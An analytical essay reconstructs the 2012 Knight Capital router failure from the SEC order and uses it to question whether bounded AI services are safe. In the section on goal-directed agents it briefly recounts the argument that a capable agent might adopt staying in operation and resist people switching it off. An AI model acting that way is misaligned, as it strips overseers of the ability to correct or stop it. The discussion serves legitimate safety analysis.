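# The 2012 Knight Capital loss and the claim that bounded automation is safe

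## The incident and the question it raises

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A botched update had set off code that Knight stopped using in 2003. For about 45 minutes the software bought and sold shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, trading more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had billions of dollars of unwanted positions (shares it owned, or had sold and now owed), and it lost more than $460 million on them. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets.

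Knight's software was not an AI system in any current sense, but it is a very clear example of software with one narrow job. The case matters to AI safety because some people in that field hope that AI systems with narrow jobs will be much safer than AI systems that pursue goals.

### Knight and its order router

When someone buys shares through an online account, the order goes to a broker, which decides where to send it. *Executing an Order*, the SEC's guide for small investors, lists the options: an exchange, an electronic network that automatically matches buyers with sellers, the broker's own inventory of shares, or a firm called a market maker. A market maker stands ready to buy or sell a stock at prices it publishes. If it buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02, it keeps two cents a share. It makes its money from this gap, called the spread. Some market makers pay brokers a penny or more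 per share to send them orders. The broker has a legal duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for its customers.

Knight was both a broker and a market maker. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, the firm committed its own capital to trades and did the vast majority of its market making through automated models. Its market-making clients were mainly other brokers and investment banks. Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, in The New York Times, that they included retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade. A private investor's order could therefore pass through Knight's computers without the investor ever having heard of the firm.

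The SEC put Knight's share of all trading in listed US stocks at about 10 percent through 2011 and 2012, counting trades for itself and for customers. Popper cites 11 percent for January to May 2012, from the data company Tabb Group. Its finances were more modest. Knight Capital Group had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2011 and earned $187 million before tax. Market making earned $256 million, but losses elsewhere in the group offset part of that. The loss of 1 August was about two and a half times the whole group's pre-tax earnings for 2011.

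The software that failed was SMARS, Knight's order router, a program that decided how to split orders to buy or sell shares and where to send the pieces. It ran on eight servers and, by the SEC's estimate, generally accounted for about 1 percent or more of all trading in listed US stocks. That would be roughly a tenth of Knight's own trading, perhaps somewhat more.

A router takes a customer's order, called the parent order, and splits it into smaller child orders, which it sends to one or more trading venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. As each trade goes through, the venue reports it and the software adds the shares to a running total. If one child order buys only 60 shares, the total goes up by 60 and the router still has to buy the other 40. The router stops when the total reaches 1,000. Without the running total, nothing in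 this simple procedure would stop the router from sending more child orders after the parent order had been filled.

Traders split orders mostly because a large order moves the price against the person who placed it. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) uses records from a big brokerage that traded for 961 institutions between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order in the data was an attempt to trade $287,000 worth of stock over 84 minutes. Sending a child order had a cost whether or not it led to a trade. Ten seconds after an aggressively priced one, quoted prices had moved by about 0.02%. So the algorithms break a big order into many small ones and vary them to hide how much the customer still wants to trade.

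The same data give a rough idea of what is normal. About 2.3 million parent orders produced over 300 million child orders, or about 130 each, and many of the child orders never traded. At that rate, the 212 parent orders that set off the trouble at Knight would have produced under 28,000 child orders. The SEC counted more than 4 million executions (completed trades), or about 19,000 for every parent order. Even this comparison favors Knight, because Beason and Wahal studied large institutional orders, while Knight's 212 were small retail orders. The trades themselves were of ordinary size, averaging about 100 shares, the same as in the example above.

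### Bounded services and goal-directed agents

The argument about AI contrasts two kinds of system. One is the bounded service, a system meant to do a given task with limited resources in limited time. The phrase comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's example is machine translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text. A very good translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the page it was given.

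A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome, and changes them when that effect changes. One example would be a program told to make its owner as much money as possible by any means it chooses. If one kind of trade stops paying, it looks for another, and if a bank closes its account, it tries a different bank. It keeps going however much it earns. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, has a glossary entry, *AI Services (CAIS)*, that contrasts a service, which finishes its task, with the feared kind of agent, which carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

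Whether a task has an end is separate from whether the system doing it chooses actions by predicting their results. A chess program looks ahead even though its game ends, and a thermostat runs indefinitely without looking ahead. The worry is about systems that look ahead in pursuit of a goal with no natural end. Drexler accordingly does not object to agents as such, and counts stable agents with well-defined tasks among the services that AI could provide.

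Such a system is both useful and dangerous because it works out for itself how to reach a goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that solving a problem requires finding the plans and intermediate goals that lead to the solution, and that a human user often cannot specify all of these in advance. An agent finds them without being told, but some of them may be unwelcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a wide range of final goals would give a capable agent the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. An agent that had adopted the goal of staying in operation would have a reason to resist people trying to switch it off.

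Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would only get in the way of a translation system's work, and Drexler makes the same point about AI services in general. This is the reason for hoping that people can get everything they want from advanced AI through many task-focused services, without building the kind of agent that might turn against them. Drexler worked out this idea in a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He does not claim that services are harmless, and devotes a chapter to their risks, but the hope rests on the idea that the worst dangers come from agents.

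The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a similar hope for a different kind of system. He has called for a "non-agentic" AI that explains the world and answers questions but takes no actions in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this system as "trustworthy and safe by design". In July 2026 his nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical argument for a predictor of this sort, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A predictor that only answers questions differs from a service that sends orders to a stock exchange, but both proposals try to make AI safer by leaving out open-ended goals.

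Drexler does not think the many AI agents now on sale have made this discussion obsolete. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that today's "agentic" workflows organize task-focused behavior and do not pursue goals autonomously. If he is right, many of the products now sold as agents are closer to bounded services, and any conclusion about the safety of services also applies to them.

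### What "bounded" is supposed to protect against

SMARS looks like a bounded service. It received and sent orders for a stated number of shares in a stated stock, and each job was supposed to end when the customer had the shares. Nobody at Knight had to fear that the router would copy itself to another machine or conceal what it was doing. It still did enough damage to threaten the firm's survival, and within a year Knight had merged with a competitor, GETCO. If a router with one task could do that much damage in 45 minutes, what does "bounded" protect against?

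"Bounded" can describe the task the designers had in mind, and in that sense SMARS was bounded all along, but the boundary did nothing to hold back the losses. If the word instead describes a limit that holds whatever the software does, the question is whether SMARS had any such limit on the morning of 1 August. A defender of bounded services might also reply that the word was only ever meant to rule out a system that works against the people trying to stop it, and that an expensive accident is a different kind of problem. That may well be correct, but it would make the claim that bounded automation is safe much weaker than it sounds.

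People who bring up Knight in discussions of AI tend to draw a lesson about agents. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod uses the loss to argue that companies should put hard limits on what AI agents can do before something goes wrong, since the router "could act faster than the organization could understand, constrain, or stop it". The advice is sensible, but meelod also grants that a trading algorithm usually works in a bounded environment and that an AI agent has a much wider range of possible actions, so the lesson applies to agents only by analogy. Knight is more directly relevant to bounded services, because the router's designers intended it to be one.

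The SMARS failure is fair evidence about AI services, even though SMARS was an ordinary program with an ordinary bug, because Drexler models AI services on ordinary software. Drexler presents it as a strength of the model that it follows established software engineering, with stable products that developers can test before release. One failure cannot show how often bounded systems go wrong, but it can count against a claim that they are unable to go wrong on this scale.

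### The SEC order as a source

Most of what the public knows about what went wrong inside Knight comes from the SEC's order of 16 October 2013. The order settled a case against Knight under the Market Access Rule, which requires US brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond set capital limits. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. It was the agency's first case under the rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

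Knight agreed to the order "without admitting or denying the findings". The findings are therefore the conclusions of the SEC's own investigators, which Knight chose not to contest and no court examined. They are detailed, down to the number of servers and warning emails, and nothing in Knight's annual report or the press coverage of the time gives a reason to doubt the main facts. Still, the SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken a rule about controls. It describes the controls Knight lacked at length, but covers the software in only a few paragraphs and reproduces no code.

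The SEC wrote in its announcement that the router sent more than 4 million orders, but its order against Knight, which is more carefully worded, gives millions of orders and over 4 million executions. The two counts can differ because one order can lead to several trades or to none. Knight announced a loss of $440 million on 2 August, the day after the event, and, as Popper reported, attributed it to newly installed trading software. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million and traced the fault to choices Knight had made in 2003 and 2005.

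## How a deployment error revived the old code

Until 2003, Knight's router used a function called Power Peg to send out child orders. A counter kept a running total of shares and signaled Power Peg when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg that year but left the code on the servers that sent orders to the live market. The code stayed there unused for nine years, but an order could still trigger it if a certain flag was set to "yes". A flag is a yes-or-no field in an order that determines which code the software runs.

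In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS's sequence of steps to use it for another application. According to the SEC, this inadvertently disabled the counting in Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and the fault affected no orders at the time because none were going through Power Peg.

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, Allspaw (2013), a web operations engineer who annotated much of the SEC's order, complains that the SEC never explains why Knight moved the counter. He points out that engineers rarely do such work without a reason. The SEC does mention the other application, but only in a later passage that Allspaw skipped. It does not identify the application or explain why the engineers thought the move was safe. They may have checked only the software that Knight was using, which no longer included Power Peg.

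### One flag with two meanings

The flag was reused because of the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), a new system for trading small investors' orders. The exchange hoped to win back some trading it had lost to market makers, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). The SEC approved the program on 3 July 2012, and it was due to open on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

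Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag. Once Knight had deleted the old function, setting the flag to "yes" would make SMARS handle the order with the new code. Every server had to be updated, because the same "yes" would still call Power Peg on any server that had the old code.

The SEC does not explain why Knight reused a flag instead of adding a new one. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a blog account whose writer heard parts of the story "second- or third-hand" from Knight insiders, says that orders reached SMARS in a compact format with a fixed number of yes-or-no positions, and that Knight had used them all. This explanation is plausible for a system built for speed, but no other source confirms it.

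On 27 July Knight began copying the new code to the eight servers, a few each day, but a technician did not copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check for SMARS, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for releasing code.

Knight installed the new code in stages, which normally lets a firm find a problem while it affects only a few machines. The staged installation could not reveal this problem because customers' RLP orders would not arrive until the program opened. Until then, the eighth server handled ordinary orders with the same code as the week before, so nothing triggered the fault. Osterrieder's university course handout, *DFF3 Knight Capital Post-Mortem*, wrongly says that there was no staged rollout and that all eight servers went live at 9:30 on 1 August. It is right, however, that orders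 carrying the flag could reach all eight servers from the first morning.

When those orders came in on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The old code was clearly the cause, because the other seven servers also ran Power Peg after Knight removed the new code from them to try to fix the problem.

### Why the loop never stopped

The SEC's description is detailed enough for a sketch of the fault, though not for a copy of Knight's program. Take again a parent order for 1,000 shares, with child orders that buy 100 each. With the counter in its original place, Power Peg would have worked roughly like this:

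```
bought = 0
while bought < 1000:
    send a child order for 100 shares
    bought = count the shares bought so far
```

The computer repeats the two indented lines for as long as "bought" is below 1,000. After the move in 2005, the code would have looked more like this:

```
bought = count the shares bought so far
while bought < 1000:
    send a child order for 100 shares
```

The same line does the counting in both versions. In the second version, it runs only once, before the first child order is sent, when the count is zero, and the loop never updates that count.

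| Child orders sent | Shares bought | "bought" in the first version | "bought" in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 (stops) | 0 |
| 11 | 1,100 | | 0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | | 0 |

After the tenth child order, the customer has all 1,000 shares and the first version stops. The second version still compares zero with 1,000, however many shares it has bought, so it keeps sending orders until something outside the loop stops it.

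On 1 August, the 212 parent orders that reached Power Peg led to trades in an average of about 1.9 million shares each. If every order had run for the full 45 minutes, each would have averaged about seven trades a second. IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu* repeated an early Bloomberg report that the old system was "multiplying stock trades by one thousand". The SEC describes no such multiplier, and the loop could produce that many trades without one. The total depended on how fast the loop ran and how long Knight took to stop it.

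The sketch leaves out many details, such as child orders that buy only some of their shares and the delay before a trading venue replies. It also assumes that Power Peg was left with an outdated zero, but the real program may have lost its total in some other way. Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss*, a 2026 reconstruction with a simulator, deals with such gaps by marking each number as either an SEC finding or an assumption. These details matter little to the basic fault, which is that the loop will not stop if new purchases do not update the number it checks.

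Soon after the event, George Michaels, a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, guessed that the algorithm had failed to register completed trades. In WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, he compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps emptying buckets of water until the place floods. Power Peg once had a way to stop, but Knight had disconnected it seven years before the event.

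Another part of Knight's order-handling system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. The SEC mentions this in one sentence, without identifying the other part or explaining whether it could send the information to SMARS. A message might not have been enough, because Power Peg would also have needed code to act on it, which had been the counter's job. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a failure in the opposite direction, in which SMARS did not report its Power Peg trades back to Knight's trading programs, so they kept sending it orders. The SEC's account does not require new orders, since each of the 212 could generate trades indefinitely.

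### Errors in the retellings

Engineers often cite Knight as a lesson in releasing software, and many blame a script, a program that copies new code to each server automatically. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues write in *Software is Infrastructure* (2025) that Knight installed the code manually and, in the same sentence, that "the deployment script failed silently". *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) adds that the script lost its remote connections to the servers. The SEC mentions no script, only a technician who did not copy the code to one server.

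Nine days after the SEC published its findings, SiliconANGLE (2013) was already putting some of the blame on "most likely horrible deployment scripts", citing comments on Reddit. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives the fullest version of this explanation, in which a script that one employee had written for convenience could not connect to a server that was down for maintenance, so it skipped that server and reported success. This is possible, since the SEC might well have used the same words to describe a technician who relied on such a script. It would also answer Allspaw's question of what made the technician confident that every server had the new code. But the same account gives SMARS ten servers instead of eight and puts the whole installation on one day, so it is a poor basis for correcting the SEC.

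According to the SEC, Knight reused the flag on purpose, as part of a plan to delete Power Peg, but did not intend for the old code to survive on one server. Bernardi and colleagues describe the reuse as inadvertent, as does *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019). Knight's flag seems to have traveled inside the orders, as a reader pointed out under Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a widely shared blog post. To turn it off, Knight would probably have had to change the systems that produced the orders. The 2019 paper instead treats the flag as a feature toggle, a switch that developers can change in the code or from a central server. Power Peg sent the orders, and a counter of shares determined when it stopped. Seven's post describes Power Peg as the code that counted the shares, which makes it hard to see why losing the count would set off a flood of orders.

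Nobody has established what Power Peg was for. Bernardi and colleagues call it a "dormant test module" that Knight never intended for live trading. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, human market makers used it to keep an order open at a fixed price, and SMARS renewed the order each time it filled, up to some very large total. That design would explain why the code kept sending orders after it lost its counter. The SEC says only that Knight used the function until 2003.

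### Which change would have broken the chain

None of Knight's four steps did any harm alone. If Knight had left Power Peg on the servers with a working counter, the code would have stopped after filling a 1,000-share order that reached it by mistake. The broken counter caused no trouble for seven years because no order called the code. Reusing the flag was safe on the seven servers that had the new software. If the new code had used a new flag, the server Knight missed might have mishandled some RLP orders, but it would not have run Power Peg.

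Tests of the new code alone could not have found the problem, because that code worked. *Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026), a study of AI coding agents that add features to a program one after another, cites Knight as an example of how checks on a single feature can miss what a system has inherited from earlier work.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg at any time before July 2012, the flag would have had no old code to call on the eighth server. Knight planned to delete it in the same update that installed the new code, so the server that missed the update kept Power Peg and didn't get the new code. Another reader of *Knightmare* suggested removing Power Peg first, checking that it was gone, and only then installing the new feature. The old code would then have run only if the technician had missed the same server twice.

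A new flag would also have kept SMARS from running Power Peg. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) presents an imagined classroom discussion in which a pupil proposes sending a new kind of message instead of reusing the flag. A server with the old software would crash when it received a message it could not handle, a supervising program would restart it, and the other servers would carry on. The pupil is thinking of Erlang, a programming language used in telephone networks, where programmers often let a faulty process crash and restart. SMARS might instead have ignored the unfamiliar flag and treated the order as an ordinary one.

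It is less clear that a retest in 2005 would have helped. The SEC thinks it could have revealed the disabled counter, but Knight would still have had to repair or delete the code. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, tests of Power Peg failed during the 2005 changes, and Knight deleted the tests because nobody used the function any more. If that is true, Knight already had evidence of a problem in 2005 and saw no reason to repair or delete the code.

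The SEC thinks a double-check in July 2012 could have caught the missed server and prevented the incident. That check probably would have worked if the second person had looked at the software on each of the eight servers. A colleague who read only the technician's notes or a script's report of success would have approved the update.

Allspaw objects to this kind of reasoning. Listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did, and knowing the outcome makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. This is a good reason not to judge the technician, whose account nobody has published. But finding out which steps the loss depended on requires asking what would have happened without each of them. Deleting the old code or adding a new flag would have protected Knight even if the technician had missed the server and nobody had noticed. A retest or a double-check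 would have worked only if someone had found the fault and dealt with it.

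## How the unwanted orders became a loss, and who bore it

The customers behind the 212 parent orders got the trades they had asked for. Whatever Power Peg traded after that belonged to Knight. If a customer had wanted to buy, the endless loop kept buying the same stock, leaving Knight with a long position, which loses money if the price falls. If a customer had wanted to sell, Knight kept selling shares it did not have and would have to buy later to deliver. That created a short position, which loses money if the price rises.

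### The size of the positions

Power Peg traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. According to the SEC, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The positions averaged more than $40 million per stock.

Together the positions came to $6.65 billion, about four and a half times the $1.46 billion in equity that Knight Capital Group had at the end of 2011.

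The long and short sides were nearly equal, which gave Knight some accidental protection against market-wide moves. If every US stock had fallen by 1 percent, Knight would have lost $35 million on the long side and gained $31.5 million on the short side. The market barely moved anyway. WGBH (2012) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average was up about 0.25 percent at 12:45 p.m. Most of the loss must therefore have come from price changes in individual stocks, many of which Knight had caused itself.

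### Why the positions lost money

Knight lost about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion, or $1.15 for every share it traded. A small part of the loss was the spread. Knight normally earned the spread as a market maker, but anyone who buys in a hurry and then resells pays it. At two cents a share, buying and reselling 397 million shares costs about $8 million. Spreads are wider in thinly traded stocks, but the average spread would have had to be more than a dollar a share to explain the whole loss.

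The effect of Knight's own orders on prices was probably much more important. Suppose a stock trades at $10 and heavy buying pushes it steadily up to $11. The buyer has paid about $10.50 a share on average. Nothing about the company has changed, so when the buying stops the price is likely to fall back toward $10. If the buyer then sells at $10, the loss is 50 cents a share, or nearly 5 percent. The buyer can't sell everything at $11, because such a large sale would push the price back down. A short seller loses money in a similar way, by driving the price down and then having to buy the shares back after it recovers.

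According to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume in 75 of the stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those 75, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The most extreme case was Wizzard Software, a small company. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported that its shares rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Knight's orders also reached General Electric, Citigroup and Ford, but probably affected their prices much less because other trading in those stocks is so heavy.

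The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) reports that other companies' programs detected the errors and began trading against Knight. If Knight was paying $11 for a $10 stock, a program could sell to Knight at $11 and buy the shares back once the price fell.

### Cancelled trades and the sale to Goldman Sachs

Exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six of them, at prices at least 30 percent away from the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Most of the affected stocks never came near that threshold. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* reported a cutoff of $4.68 for Wizzard, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A purchase of Wizzard at $14 was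 therefore cancelled, but one at $4.60 stood, even though it was 28 percent above the open.

Knight also asked the SEC for relief from the mistaken trades and did not get it. In an Associated Press story carried by Lincoln Daily News (2012), its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but complained that "by any definition this was an error". It was, but Knight had made the error, not the people on the other side of the trades. Some of them had probably already resold the shares, and cancelling the trades would have moved part of Knight's loss to them.

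Knight then had to get rid of the positions. *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), a blog post that quotes CNBC, says that Knight was reluctant to sell on the open market, waited until trading closed at 4 p.m. and sold the positions to Goldman Sachs in one block. Goldman bought at a discount, according to The Irish Times' *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. A buyer would want a discount for taking on billions of dollars of stock that it could not resell quickly without moving prices again.

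According to the same blog post, Goldman charged Knight $440 million for the transaction. That counts the whole loss as Goldman's fee, but some of it had probably built up before the sale as prices returned to normal. None of these accounts separates the fee from the earlier losses. They also give little detail on how Knight closed its short positions, although Knight stated the next day that it had traded out of everything.

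Knight did not have enough capital to wait for better prices. US brokers must keep a minimum amount of liquid capital, and when they calculate how much they have, they must deduct part of the value of the shares they hold in case prices fall. A 10 percent deduction on $6.65 billion would have been $665 million, nearly half of Knight's equity. Advanced Trading, citing a newspaper report, wrote that the positions would have left Knight with too little capital to open the next day.

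"Lost in 45 minutes" is shorthand. In that time Knight acquired positions that it could not keep and could not sell without a heavy loss. The size of the loss depended on the prices it got afterwards.

### The different figures for the loss

In October Knight Capital (2012) raised its first estimate of the loss in its third-quarter results, and its annual report later added more costs.

| Amount | What it covers |
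|---|---|
| $440 million | Knight's first estimate of the trading loss |
| $457.6 million | The final trading loss |
| $461.1 million | The trading loss and $3.5 million in professional fees up to September |
| $468.1 million | The trading loss and all related legal and professional costs in 2012 |

The SEC puts the loss on the positions at $460 million, which is close to both of the middle amounts but slightly too high if $457.6 million is right. The difference is too small to affect any argument about the case.

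A much larger figure also appears in the press. Wagner's story opens with a third-quarter loss of $764.3 million "because of a software glitch". That figure is the loss to ordinary shareholders, and it includes a $143 million write-down of intangible assets and a $373.4 million accounting entry for the cheap shares that Knight gave its rescuers.

### The rescue and the merger

The loss used up about a third of Knight's equity, which a company could survive on paper, but a broker also needs daily cash and the trust of other firms. Knight had only about $365 million in cash at the end of June, according to Knight Capital's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012). The fund manager Vanguard was one of the customers that stopped sending it orders, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. In a notice to its shareholders, Knight Capital (2012) described a loss of confidence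 among customers and trading partners, followed by a "liquidity crisis" that threatened its ability to operate. Knight told the New York Stock Exchange that there was "grave doubt" about whether it could continue without new money at once, according to the exchange's filing, which the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012).

On Monday 6 August, five days after the event, six firms put $400 million into Knight: Jefferies, Blackstone, Stephens, Stifel, Knight's customer TD Ameritrade and its competitor GETCO. In return they received preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Knight had 98 million shares already, and conversion would add about 267 million, giving the six firms 73 percent of the company. The exchange normally required a shareholder vote on such a large issue, but it waived the requirement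 because the delay might have put Knight out of business.

Knight's shares traded at $10.33 early in the week of the event, according to Newser's *Knight Capital Gets $400M Rescue Deal* (2012). They fell 32 percent on Wednesday and another 63 percent on Thursday, to $2.58. In December GETCO agreed to a merger that offered Knight's shareholders $3.75 a share in cash or one share in the combined company, as Fox Business reported in *Knight Capital Agrees to Sweetened $1.4B Buyout from Getco*. The merger took effect on 1 July 2013. At $3.75, a shareholder from before the event got back a little over a third of the stock's earlier price, while a share acquired in the rescue for $1.50 had gained 150 percent.

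### What "catastrophic" means here

In its order against Knight, the SEC warned that weak control of trading technology can have "potentially catastrophic consequences" for a firm, its customers, their trading partners, investors and the market. The events of 1 August affected these groups very differently.

The people who owned Knight before August 2012 lost most of their investment. Its 98 million shares were worth about $1 billion early in the week and about $250 million by Thursday's close. That drop of roughly $750 million was well above the trading loss, presumably because investors also expected Knight to lose customers or fail. The rescue then gave most of the company to new owners. The business survived, and many of its customers soon came back.

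Knight said that its clients were not negatively affected. This may be true of the orders those clients had placed with Knight, but the SEC found that the price movements affected other people in the market. Some received worse prices than they would have without Knight's trades, and others received better ones. Someone who bought an inflated stock that morning overpaid, and the seller gained the same amount. Nobody has published a total for these gains and losses. The people who lost money had not agreed to bear the risk of Knight's software.

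Knight also sold shares short without first arranging to borrow them, although the rules require it. The buyers were relying on Knight to find and deliver the shares on time. If Knight had collapsed before delivering them, the failure could have spread to firms that had only traded with it.

The harm to society as a whole was far smaller than $460 million, because most of the trading loss was money transferred to others rather than wealth destroyed. When Knight paid $11 for a share worth $10, the extra dollar went to the seller. The transfers went to traders who sold to Knight at high prices or bought from it at low ones, and possibly to Goldman, though part of Goldman's discount was fair payment for taking a risk. Taxpayers may also have borne some of the loss. Knight could deduct the loss from its taxable income, which reduced it to roughly $300 million after tax, but the traders who profited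 would have owed tax on their gains.

Knight spent about $10 million on legal and professional work related to the event, and raising the rescue money cost another $40.5 million. Much of this was a real cost rather than a transfer, because it paid for skilled work that nobody would have needed if the router had stopped on time. Any damage to investors' trust in the market is harder to price.

Little evidence suggests that the event endangered the financial system. The US stock market was worth $16.4 trillion at the time, according to InvestmentNews' *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*, so Knight's loss was about 0.003 percent of it. By comparison, the "flash crash" of May 2010 briefly erased about $1 trillion of market value. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, called the Knight event "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012). But she said that rules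 introduced after the flash crash, including automatic halts in stocks whose prices moved too far, had limited the event's impact.

Even a sudden closure of Knight might not have done much wider damage. The New York Stock Exchange had reason to stress the danger because it was arguing for an emergency waiver, but it wrote only that there could be "some disruption" to Knight's customers. Christopher Nagy, a consultant and former TD Ameritrade employee whom Popper interviewed, thought large retail brokers would find alternatives but smaller firms might struggle to replace Knight immediately.

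People who worry about catastrophic AI accidents usually have harm to society in mind, whereas Knight's narrow system nearly destroyed the company that ran it. That difference is important, but it depended partly on when Knight stopped the orders. Shareholders bear a company's losses until its equity runs out, and then its lenders and trading partners bear them. If Knight had kept losing money at the same average rate, its $1.46 billion of equity would have lasted less than two and a half hours. This is a rough estimate, since larger positions would have been harder to sell and the exchanges might have stepped in. But the US trading day lasts six and a half hours, and nothing in Power Peg's code would have stopped it before the close.

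## Why no limit and no person stopped it sooner

Knight had several safeguards outside Power Peg, but most either checked orders before they reached SMARS or depended on an employee noticing a problem. It had no enforced limit (one that software applies by blocking an action) on the orders that SMARS sent to the market.

### The emails before the market opened

The first sign of trouble came almost an hour and a half before the losses began. Some customers had sent RLP orders for pre-market trading, the session before the 9:30 open, and SMARS processed these too. According to the SEC, between about 8:01 a.m. and the open, another Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

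Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not review them when they came in. The SEC doesn't mention how many such emails the group received on a normal morning, so it is hard to judge the people who ignored them. The word "disabled" in the emails might also have reassured someone who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier.

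Still, the emails named the function at fault. An employee who wondered why the router was trying to use retired code might have found the missed server before the open. Nobody used the emails after 9:30 either, though they were a strong clue to what was going wrong.

The SEC thinks Knight could have prevented the event by making the emails part of its system monitoring. That would have worked only if the alerts had stood out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how AI companies should respond to dangerous incidents, warns that frequent false alarms cause "alert fatigue", in which operators stop treating alerts as emergencies. An alert for every rejected order could soon have become as easy to ignore as the emails were. It would have been more useful to alert staff when the same error occurred dozens of times on the day of a software release.

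### Checks on quantity and price

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customer orders inside the firm, all before orders reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders passed these checks because nothing was wrong with them. The errors began inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the market.

As an example of a missing control, the SEC describes one that compares the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, such a control could add the shares already bought to those in child orders still waiting to trade, and block any new child order that would take the total above 1,000. With child orders of 100 shares, it would have blocked the eleventh. Power Peg's old counter did much the same arithmetic, but a separate program would have kept working after Knight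 moved the counter in 2005. It would not have needed information about flags or which server had which code.

SMARS did enforce a price limit. When a parent order to buy arrived, Knight capped its price at 9.5 percent above the National Best Offer, the lowest price at which anyone was then offering the stock. For an order to sell, the limit was 9.5 percent below the National Best Bid, the highest price anyone was offering to pay. The same limits applied to the child orders, so if the best offer was $10.00 when a parent order to buy arrived, none of its child orders could buy at more than $10.95.

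The cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the open and meant to send to the opening auction, in which an exchange collects orders and then matches them at a single price. According to the SEC, the 212 parent orders were in this group, so the only enforced limit on SMARS's output did not apply to them.

A price cap would have helped only a little, because it does not limit the number of orders. SMARS could have kept buying a $10 stock all day at $10.90. The cap would have made a difference in an extreme case like Wizzard, whose shares went above $14. If the best offer had been $3.50, Wizzard's closing price the night before, the cap would have stopped Knight from paying more than about $3.83. But the SEC identifies price moves of more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

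### The 33 Account and PMON

When a trade came back from the market, Knight's systems tried to match it to the unfilled part of a parent order. Trades they could not match went into a holding account called the 33 Account. Power Peg's extra trades had no unfilled order to match, so they accumulated there. Knight's bookkeeping was therefore separating most of the erroneous trades from the genuine ones while the event was still happening.

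Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account's gross position, meaning its long and short positions added together instead of cancelling out. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion by that measure, more than 3,300 times the limit. Exceeding the limit did not stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to any software that could block orders. Knight also had no automatic limit for the firm as a whole. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count unfilled orders that Knight had already sent to the market.

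In a 2013 footnote, the SEC says that Knight's software automatically shuts down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceed their profit-and-loss limits. The footnote is in the present tense, so the shutdown may not have existed in August 2012. If it did, Knight knew how to build an enforced limit but had not built one for its router.

To monitor its overall exposure, Knight relied mainly on a program called PMON, which displayed positions after trades had taken place. PMON sent no alerts, and it did not display limits, so the person watching had to know that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and on 1 August its reports were inaccurate.

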